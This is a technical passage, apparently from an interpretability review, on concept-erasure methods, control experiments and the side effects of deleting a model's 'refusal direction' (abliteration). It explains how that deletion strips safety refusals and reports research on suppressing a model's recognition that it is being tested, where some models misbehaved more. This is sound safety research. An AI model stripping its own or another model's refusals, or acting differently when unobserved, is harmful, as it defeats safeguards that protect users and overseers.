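| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

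Deleting part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B increased its loss by 1.04 bits per byte with LEACE and by 2.55 with SAL. Both methods remove all the linear information about parts of speech from the activations they edit, so the loss of that information can't explain the extra 1.51 bits per byte with SAL. A researcher who had only the SAL result and attributed the whole increase to the model's reliance on parts of speech would have overestimated that reliance by a factor of about 2.5.

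SAL differs from LEACE in two ways that could explain the extra damage. It deletes the average activation's component along the chosen directions, which LEACE keeps, and it doesn't use correlated coordinates to fill in what it removes.

LEACE's figure may also be an overestimate. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models predicted text worse than token frequencies alone would, though a model that had lost only parts of speech should still be able to use token frequencies. The models' weights are fixed and were not trained on the activations that scrubbing produces, so the edit itself may cause some of the damage. The LEACE results are strong evidence that these models use linear part-of-speech information, but they don't show how much of the drop in performance comes from removing it.

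### Why random directions are a weak control

Random deletions barely affected the LLaMA models, as we would expect from geometry alone, since a random direction in d dimensions carries on average only 1/d of a vector's squared length. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) deleted directions for 17 concepts from 29 language models. Deleting a concept's own direction reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept by an average of 66.3%, compared with 0.07% for a random direction. Henry notes that 0.07% is the chance level of 1/d. The ratio of the two figures therefore grows with the width of the model and doesn't measure how specific the concept's direction is.

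Directions fitted to real activations also tend to account for more variance than random directions. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), a fitted direction accounted for 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance in five sets of text vectors, while random directions averaged 0.049% to 0.259%. Deleting the fitted direction therefore removed at least six times as much variance as deleting an average random one, whatever the fitted direction represented. To remove 3% of the variance from activations with 4,096 dimensions, we would need to delete about 123 random directions.

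A random direction is nearly perpendicular to every other concept as well as the one being tested. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a direction linked to declining to answer. Random directions in the model Qwen3-4B had cosines of about 0 ± 0.02 with it and produced no systematic change in behaviour. This is evidence that not every change of similar size has the same effect, but it doesn't rule out that another concept's direction, such as one for uncertainty, would have worked just as well.

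Random deletions are more informative when they reproduce an effect than when they don't. Haghighatkhah and colleagues deleted 35 random directions from word vectors without first removing gender, and agreement with human similarity judgements improved by nearly two thirds as much as it did with INLP.

A similar result holds for stereotypes. One test scores whether male names lie closer than female names to words about careers, with zero meaning no difference. The score was 0.173 after a single mean projection and 0.008 after 35 rounds of INLP. But a mean projection followed by 34 random deletions did as well as INLP on average. Random deletions alone slightly increased the scores in most cases, so the targeted deletion was necessary. The extra benefit of INLP's later rounds, however, seems to come from having fewer dimensions.

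### Stronger controls

Haghighatkhah and colleagues improved on the usual control by favouring random directions along which the word vectors vary a lot. Shuffling the concept labels and computing a new difference in means has a similar effect, because the averages of two random groups differ only by sampling noise, which is largest along high-variance directions. Shuffling also tests whether the fitting procedure would do harm whatever the labels. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, deleting a direction fitted to shuffled labels left the probe's performance largely unchanged.

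A control can also match the size of the change. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) deletes a set of sparse autoencoder features and builds a control set by adding other features at random until deleting them would remove a vector of about the same length from the activation. *DV-Lens* (2026) uses the same kind of control for edits to a model's weights. Targeted edits had an average success rate of 30.8%, compared with 3.1% for random edits of the same size. Each targeted edit was compared with only one random edit, so the results don't show how much the success rate varies between random edits.

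*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied how Llama 3.3 70B corrects itself when steering disrupts its answers. Disabling 26 autoencoder features linked to self-correction made the model correct itself much less often. Disabling three control sets of 26 features, matched for similar activation statistics, didn't reduce self-correction at all. The targeted and control deletions had similar effects on the quality of the model's first attempts, so a difference in general damage is unlikely to explain the result.

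None of these controls tests whether deleting a related concept would have the same effect. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) tests this in a model that solves the same task in two languages. It deletes the subspace that carries the answer in one language and tests the model in the other. For comparison, it also deletes the answer subspace found in a separately trained model, and random subspaces of the same size. If deleting the other language's subspace harms performance but deleting the separately trained model's doesn't, the two languages probably share directions that are particular to this model.

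A related control for the hiring screener would be to delete a subspace that predicts applicants' age about as well as the original subspace predicts gender. If both deletions changed the ranking of applicants in the same way, we would have little reason to attribute the change to gender.

### An effect can point to the wrong subspace

Even if editing a subspace has a large effect on behaviour in the expected way, the model may not normally use that subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* for activation patching, which replaces an activation's component along a direction with the component from another input.

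Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. Its hidden values are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The output ignores the first value, and the second is always zero, so the output normally comes entirely from the third. Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the third value unchanged. If the input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5.

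Deletion can mislead us in the same way. Deleting v from (x, 0, x) leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output is −x + x = 0 for every input. Deleting the third value would also give zero, so we can't tell from the output alone which direction carries the signal. Deleting v has this effect because v combines the first value, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, with the second, which can affect the output but is 0 for every input before the deletion.

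Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which the model has to choose between two names. They searched one MLP layer for a direction that represents which name comes first. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, slightly increased the preference, by 8%. At least three quarters of the dimensions inside the layer have no effect on its output. When they removed the direction's component in those dimensions, its effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with an effect of 140.7% before and 127.5% after. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

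*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that this check would also reject the third hidden value in the copying network, which does carry the signal. The direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does affect it. Patching with only the second part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

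This objection depends on using the part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do, the output becomes 5. But the same happens with the part of v that the output depends on. In a network with a single output, the rescaled check can't distinguish the two directions, so the example doesn't settle the matter.

Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues argue that several parts of the model contribute to the choice, so one part can matter without changing the answer on its own. The two groups also disagree about whether "illusion" is the right word. Wu and colleagues think these effects reflect how the network actually represents information. Makelov and colleagues think almost every MLP layer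 between two communicating parts would contain such a direction, and find it implausible that all these layers really represent the feature.

One way to check for other damage is to compare deleting a direction with deleting the whole component that contains it. If deleting the direction has a much larger effect, the edit has probably disturbed a balance between parts that normally cancel each other out, or activated a part that is normally unused.

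### Scoring removal and isolation together

Some benchmarks measure both whether an edit changes its target and whether it leaves other attributes alone. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests this by patching facts about cities, people, objects and other entities. For example, patching the continent from Tokyo into Paris should change the model's answer about Paris's continent to Asia, but its answer about the language Parisians speak should still be French. The "cause" score is the share of questions about the target whose answer changes as intended. The "isolation" score is the share of questions about other attributes whose answer stays the same. The final score is the average of the two.

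An edit that does nothing scores 0 for cause (changing the intended attribute) and 1 for isolation (leaving other attributes unchanged). Replacing everything about Paris with Tokyo scores 1 for cause and 0 for isolation. Both edits average 0.5, so an average of 0.6 is only slightly better than either. On Llama 2 7B, the best method was one that Huang and colleagues trained for both cause and isolation. A perfect score may be impossible for some pairs of attributes, because changing a city's country often changes its continent too.

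For deletions, *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, includes a score called targeted probe perturbation. It uses one linear probe per class, such as a profession or a news topic, and deletes the autoencoder features most relevant to one class at a time. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) defines the score as

(average fall in the targeted probes' accuracy) − (average fall in the other probes' accuracy)

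The score is 25 if the targeted probe loses 30 points and the others lose 5, but also if the targeted probe loses 25 and the others lose none. The second deletion is less complete but cleaner, so the targeted probe's loss and the others' loss are worth reporting separately. The score also measures changes in the probes' performance, not in the model's own behaviour. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the benchmark calculates it on only two data sets.

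*SAEBench* also tests whether deleting features can stop a probe from relying on a misleading correlation. The score is the share of lost accuracy that the probe regains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The test doesn't retrain the probe, so a good score doesn't show that a new probe would avoid the correlation. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) consider current benchmarks on language models too noisy to distinguish better autoencoder designs from worse ones. They propose synthetic data with known features instead.

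Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, ran a wider test of six erasure methods for image models. Most of these methods retrain the model or edit its weights without deleting a subspace, but the same question about specificity applies. The benchmark has 5,056 prompts, covering 79 kinds of object with 64 descriptions each, such as "small red wooden car". The table shows how often an image classifier recognised the requested concept in images from edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Like the probe score above, the last column is the fall in recognition for erased concepts minus the fall for other concepts.

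| Method | Erased concepts | Other concepts | Difference between the falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 92.2% | |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 37 points |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 35 points |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 31 points |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 27 points |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 32.8% | 53.9% | 22 points |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 19 points |

RECE removes more of the target concept than UCE but also damages other concepts more, so the difference between removal and damage is nearly the same for both methods. Which one is better depends on whether incomplete removal or damage to other concepts matters more to the user.

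All six methods look far less specific on this larger set than in tests with a few simple prompts. When Zhang, Cheng and colleagues erased one of ten objects with UCE, recognition of the other nine fell by 6.7 points. On the larger set, recognition of other concepts fell by 25 points. Concepts similar to the erased one were affected most.

The erased concepts were also easy to bring back. After Saha and colleagues erased a broad category such as "vehicle", requests for a more specific member, such as a car, still produced it in more than 80% of cases across six categories. Erasure also made the model attach attributes to the wrong objects more often, which a test that requested only the erased object would not detect. With "couch" erased, a request for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant.

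### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

Developers face the same problem in safety assessments when they suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both misbehaved more after such an edit. The models may behave worse when they don't recognise a test, which is the effect the testers want to measure. But the subtracted vector may also overlap with directions for caution or for recognising harm, in which case subtracting it would weaken the models' safeguards directly.

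Subtracting random vectors of the same length as the test-recognition vector would show whether any change of that size makes a model misbehave. It wouldn't show whether the misbehaviour came from overlap with the directions for caution, because random vectors barely overlap with those directions. A better control would subtract vectors for related concepts, such as fiction or suspicion of the user, with their strength adjusted to do as much general damage as the test-recognition vector. If these increased misbehaviour just as much, the original increase would be poor evidence about the effect of test recognition.

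Testers could also measure isolation by asking questions whose answers shouldn't depend on whether the model thinks it is in a test, such as how dangerous various actions are. If the model judged danger less accurately after the subtraction, the edit would have changed more than test recognition, and some of the extra misbehaviour could come from this poorer judgement.

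## What did deleting the refusal direction remove besides refusal?

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied refusal in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a single direction with a large effect on refusal, computed as the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Deleting this direction throughout the model made it refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. Others have since published many models edited this way, a practice known as abliteration, and often present them as the original models without the refusals.

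### General benchmarks

Arditi and colleagues gave the models the same tests before and after deleting the refusal direction. One test, TruthfulQA, consists of questions for which a popular answer is false, such as what happens to chewing gum after someone swallows it. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model they tested in each of five families.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Science (ARC) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | TruthfulQA |
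|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

After the deletion, scores stayed within the 99% confidence intervals of the original scores in all of the 13 models except Yi 34B and Qwen 7B. On the first three tests, small rises and falls roughly canceled out across the five models, but TruthfulQA scores fell in all five.

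Staying within a 99% interval is weak evidence that nothing changed. TruthfulQA has 817 questions. If each one counts as right or wrong, the interval around a score of 50% extends about 4.5 points in either direction, so a real fall of 3.5 points would stay within it. The agreement between models is more informative, since scores would fall in all five by chance only once in 32 times.

### Why did TruthfulQA fall?

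Arditi and colleagues suggest that the TruthfulQA score fell because the benchmark's questions are close to the subject matter of refusals, with categories that include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. They also cite earlier work in which training a model further to remove refusals lowered its score. If they are right, any method of removing refusal should lower the score. Another possibility is that the deleted direction overlaps with directions that help the model choose true answers. In that case, deleting a different direction could remove refusal with a smaller drop in the score.

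Under both explanations, the deletion changed more than refusal, because picking a false answer from a list instead of a true one doesn't involve refusing.

In 2026, *I bet abliteration's cost was sloppy implementation* tested whether choosing the direction carefully would avoid the loss in TruthfulQA score. It compared two edited versions of Qwen3.5-27B, a popular one based on a crudely chosen direction and a new one whose direction had passed a check for side effects on harmless requests. The original model scored 58.4%. The crude edit lowered this by 7.0 points and the careful edit by 6.2. The author had bet that about three quarters of the loss came from the crude choice, but only about an eighth did. The careful edit also removed refusal more thoroughly, so its smaller loss didn't come from deleting less.

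The post concludes that most of the loss is intrinsic to abliterating this model, but both directions it compared were differences in means, so we can't tell from this comparison what deleting other kinds of direction would do. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) trained a direction to control refusal while changing the answers to harmless requests as little as possible. Across seven other models, deleting the difference in means lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points, and deleting the trained direction lowered them by 1.8 to 4.4. The trained direction removed refusal about as well as the difference in means and avoided about 40% of the loss on average.

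So at least part of the loss in those models was avoidable collateral damage. The rest could have either cause. One could test this by comparing the fall in scores on questions about conspiracies and stereotypes with the fall on questions that no model would refuse. If the loss came from nearby content, scores on the second group should hardly change.

### Lost knowledge or different answers?

A model can score lower on TruthfulQA because it has lost information about what is true, or because it still has the information but answers differently. If it has lost the information, a probe should be less accurate at distinguishing true statements from false ones.

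A separate 2026 experiment ran this test on the carefully edited Qwen3.5-27B. The probe was right 87.3% of the time before the deletion and 86.7% after it. The share of questions on which the model ranked the true answer above a false one fell from 49.9% to 46.3%. When the model wrote its own answers, the share containing at least one false claim rose from 18.6% to 30.6%. This share rose less for Llama 3.1 8B and did not rise for Gemma 2 9B. The Gemma result is hard to reconcile with the 8.3-point fall that Wollschläger and colleagues found on the same model using a different scoring method.

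These results are evidence against a loss of knowledge. But a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can read, so the deletion may have made the model less able to use its knowledge when answering.

Some of the new errors were unrelated to sensitive subjects. When asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the original model replied that the composer is unknown, while the edited model named one. Saying that a question has no known answer is a little like refusing, so the deletion may have weakened a more general tendency to withhold an answer when the model doesn't have a good one.

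### Decisions with nothing to refuse

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for side effects on a task that never leads to refusals. Each model played the research director of a fund, read the same analysts' reports and debate, and then bet on whether a share would rise or fall. The bets covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks. One original model from the Gemma family, one from the Qwen family and an abliterated version of each made every decision five times, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The original models refused none of their 10,800 decisions.

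The model also had to state its confidence, choose how many weeks the bet should run, and write one sentence criticizing its own decision. The table shows how the abliterated versions differed from the originals.

| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bets on a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
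| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Share of bets that run for one week | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |

The increase in optimism is the best supported of these results, because Fafuła predicted it before collecting the data. The 95% confidence interval is 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. The market's rise during the study is unlikely to explain the increase, because the original and edited models read the same reports and the gap between them remained in weeks when the market fell (9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen). A general loss of ability is also an unlikely cause. The edited Qwen followed the formatting instructions as well as the original, and the edited Gemma did only slightly worse.

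The other results are more tentative. A second prediction, that abliteration would reduce the number of low-confidence decisions, failed because there were hardly any to begin with. Fafuła also finalised the list of doubt words only after the experiment.

Fafuła considers the opposite shifts in confidence the most surprising finding. Gemma's average fell by less than a hundredth of the scale, though the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or lower rose from 16% to 30%. Qwen's average rose more than ten times as much as Gemma's fell. The effect on confidence clearly depends on the model, but the difference in the size of the shifts matters more than the difference in their direction.

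The study's design limits what we can conclude about the deletion itself. The same publisher made both edited models and hasn't fully disclosed how, so they may differ from the originals in other ways. The study also had no control deletion, so we don't know whether removing an unrelated direction would have made the models equally optimistic. All the decisions came from one task, in Polish, with the model in one role. The shift might reflect a general tendency to be positive or agreeable rather than anything to do with risk.

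Edited models can also have faults unrelated to the deletion. The edited Gemma came with an outdated prompt template, which garbled its instructions. Fafuła noticed this, discarded the results and repeated that part of the experiment with the right template. Otherwise, readers could have mistaken the effects of the garbled instructions for a side effect of abliteration.

Fafuła argues that because the task involves no refusals, every change must be a side effect. That follows if the direction represents only refusal. But if it represents something broader, such as danger, it could be active when a model processes text about a risky share, even with no reason to refuse. Deleting it would then make the model less cautious, and the extra bets on a rise and the fewer words of doubt would be direct effects of removing that concept.

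The shifts in optimism may also have occurred because the deleted direction overlaps with unrelated features. Fafuła considers damage to those features an unlikely cause because it should produce noise, whereas the shifts were consistent. But if activations have a nonzero average component along the deleted direction, removing it also shifts them consistently, which could bias every decision the same way.

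### Refusal or harmfulness?

Arditi and colleagues use the name "refusal direction" only to describe what the direction does. They acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning. One of their examples fits the "harm" or "danger" interpretation. When they added the direction while Gemma 7B answered a question about the benefits of yoga, the model refused on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

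The way they computed the direction can't separate the two concepts, because a model normally refuses the harmful examples and answers the harmless ones. Subtracting and adding the average for harmful requests that the model answers splits the difference into two parts:

mean(harmful, refused) − mean(harmless, answered)

= [mean(harmful, refused) − mean(harmful, answered)]

\+ [mean(harmful, answered) − mean(harmless, answered)]

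The refusal direction is the sum of the two brackets. The first compares refused and answered requests that are all harmful, so it reflects refusal. The second compares harmful and harmless requests that the model answers, so it reflects harmfulness.

Suppose the first number in an activation records harm and the second records refusal. A harmful request that the model refuses gives (1, 1) and a harmless one that it answers gives (0, 0), so the difference in means is (1, 1). Deleting that direction turns the harmful request's activation into (0, 0). The model stops refusing, but it also loses the signal that the request was harmful.

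In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared the usual refusal direction in Gemma 2 9B with the difference between refused and answered requests, holding harmfulness constant. The average cosine was 0.47 for harmful requests and 0.10 for harmless ones. By the 1 − ρ² rule, deleting the usual direction would remove 22% of the squared length of the difference for harmful requests and 1% for harmless ones. When the usual direction was computed from another set of prompts, the cosines rose to 0.68 and 0.39.

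In this model, the usual direction depends heavily on the contrast between harmful and harmless requests. The evidence about harmless requests is weaker because models refuse few of them and the resulting direction varies more from sample to sample.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that harmfulness and refusal are easiest to read at different places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last of the formatting tokens that end the prompt, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. When the model was about to answer a harmful request, its activations therefore resembled those for other harmful requests at the first position and those for other answered requests at the second.

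Adding either direction to a harmless request made the models refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to tell the directions apart. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

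The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret because the test counted "No" as a refusal, as a reader pointed out in the discussion of an online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. A direction that makes "No" more likely would give the same result whether or not it changed the model's judgement of harm. The authors replied that the direction may produce words associated with refusal without representing a decision to decline.

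These experiments added directions instead of deleting them. To test whether deletion spares the model's judgement of harm, researchers could delete the refusal direction and ask the same question about harmful requests. If the model still replied "Certainly", the deletion would have left that judgement intact. The result would depend on which direction they deleted, because the usual one includes the difference in harmfulness.

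*HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions. It describes attacks that suppress both before the model starts to answer, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that some attacks weaken refusal but leave much of the judgement of harm in place. *HARC* proposes training that links the two directions, so that recognising harm makes the model more likely to refuse.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

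Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety, such as being unable to hear an audio file or not being given the text to translate. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Six involved safety or content rules, two involved requests that exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person, and two involved incomplete or unanswerable requests. The other was mistaken refusal of harmless requests that look harmful.

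In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for two different kinds of refusal typically had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6. The most similar pair, hate speech and help with crime, had a cosine of 0.92, while incomplete requests and mistaken refusals were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.06. Sampling error can't explain these differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same kind had cosines of about 0.95 or more. Subject matter may explain some of them, since requests about crime differ from incomplete requests in many ways besides the reason for refusing.

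Joad and colleagues then deleted a direction derived from safety refusals. The table shows how many non-safety requests Gemma still refused, out of 47 of each kind that it had originally refused. The cosines are measured against the direction for general safety refusals, which may differ slightly from the one they deleted.

| Request | Cosine | Refusals that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 0.23 | 45% |
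| Needs abilities the model lacks | 0.30 | 45% |
| Has no definite answer | 0.31 | 45% |
| Is incomplete | 0.13 | 34% |

Joad and colleagues reported that all three models they tested still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests after the deletion, although some figures for Llama and Qwen were as low as 11% and 15%. The results for Gemma are the most reliable because all three models were given requests that Gemma had refused before the deletion. Llama and Qwen might have answered some of those requests even before the deletion.

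If the purpose was to remove only safety refusals, the deletion removed too much, because more than half of Gemma's other refusals went too. A model that no longer says it can't hear a recording may invent a transcript. The deletion removed too little if the purpose was to remove refusal in general, since a large part of it remained.

The overlap between the directions is too small to explain the damage on its own. The other directions have cosines of 0.13 to 0.31 with the safety direction, so deleting it removes only 2% to 10% of their squared length, yet 55% to 66% of the refusals disappeared. A small loss may be enough to push many requests below the threshold for refusal, or later layers may rely on a component that all kinds of refusal share.

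Other results support the idea that the directions share a component. Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests. In Gemma, the choice of direction mainly affected the reason given for refusing. Every refusal produced with the direction for treating the model as a person cited the model's limitations, while every refusal produced with the general safety direction cited harm or ethics. This difference was weaker in Llama and Qwen.

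Joad and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to compare the kinds of refusal. For each kind, they listed the 1,000 features that best separated refused requests from harmless, answered ones. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. This overlap probably overstates how much the kinds of refusal share, because most of the lists used the same pool of harmless requests. A feature that was unusually inactive on those requests could appear on many lists even if it had nothing to do with refusal.

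### Many directions for one behaviour

Even safety refusals respond to more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues searched Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They call such a region a concept cone. With perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N, the cone contains every direction of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, where no λ is negative and at least one is positive

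With two directions, b₁ and b₂, the cone is a quarter of a plane, which includes b₁ + b₂ but not b₁ − b₂. Deleting any direction in the cone should reduce refusal, and adding it should increase refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. The effect weakened as they added dimensions, especially in smaller models.

A model can have a cone of refusal directions even if it has only one mechanism for refusal. Suppose harmful requests have the activation (1, 1), harmless ones have (0, 0), and the model refuses whenever the two numbers add up to more than 1.5. Deleting either number's direction sets that number to 0, which lowers the sum for a harmful request to 1, so the model stops refusing. Adding 2 along either direction makes the model refuse a harmless request. The two directions are perpendicular and both pass the test, as does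 every direction between them, but the model uses only the sum.

This simple model could also explain why the effect is weaker in larger cones. If the signal is spread equally across five perpendicular directions, deleting one removes only a fifth of it. The language model would then stop refusing only if the request had been close to the refusal threshold.

We might expect perpendicular directions to be independent, since deleting one doesn't change the component along the other at the same layer. But later layers are nonlinear. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means and found that deleting either one made the other less prominent in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions u and v meet it over a set of layers if, at every one of those layers,

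cos(x, u) = cos(x after deleting v, u), and

cos(x, v) = cos(x after deleting u, v)

Here x is the activation at that layer. The deletion applies at every layer, so effects that build up through the network also count.

The condition uses cosines, which also depend on the activation's length. If x is (3, 4), its cosine with the second direction is 0.8. Deleting the first direction leaves (0, 4), whose cosine with the second direction is 1, even though the second component is still 4. In an activation with thousands of other components, one deletion usually changes the length very little, so the condition can still hold approximately. Wollschläger and colleagues used harmful requests to train directions that meet the condition as closely as possible.

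They found several refusal directions that were nearly independent of the difference in means and of one another. Each had a weaker effect than the one before, but deleting them together had a larger effect than deleting one alone. They conclude that several separate mechanisms produce refusal. The results fit that view and also the threshold example, where deleting the first number leaves the second unchanged and deleting both removes more of the sum. Representational independence shows that the directions don't affect each other's strength, but the same part of the model could still use all of them.

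The same condition could help explain the side effects. Researchers could delete the refusal direction and measure whether directions for truth, danger or confidence become weaker in later layers, on TruthfulQA questions and stock-market reports as well as harmful requests. A change would suggest that the deletion affects later layers in a way that the cosine between two directions at a single layer can miss.
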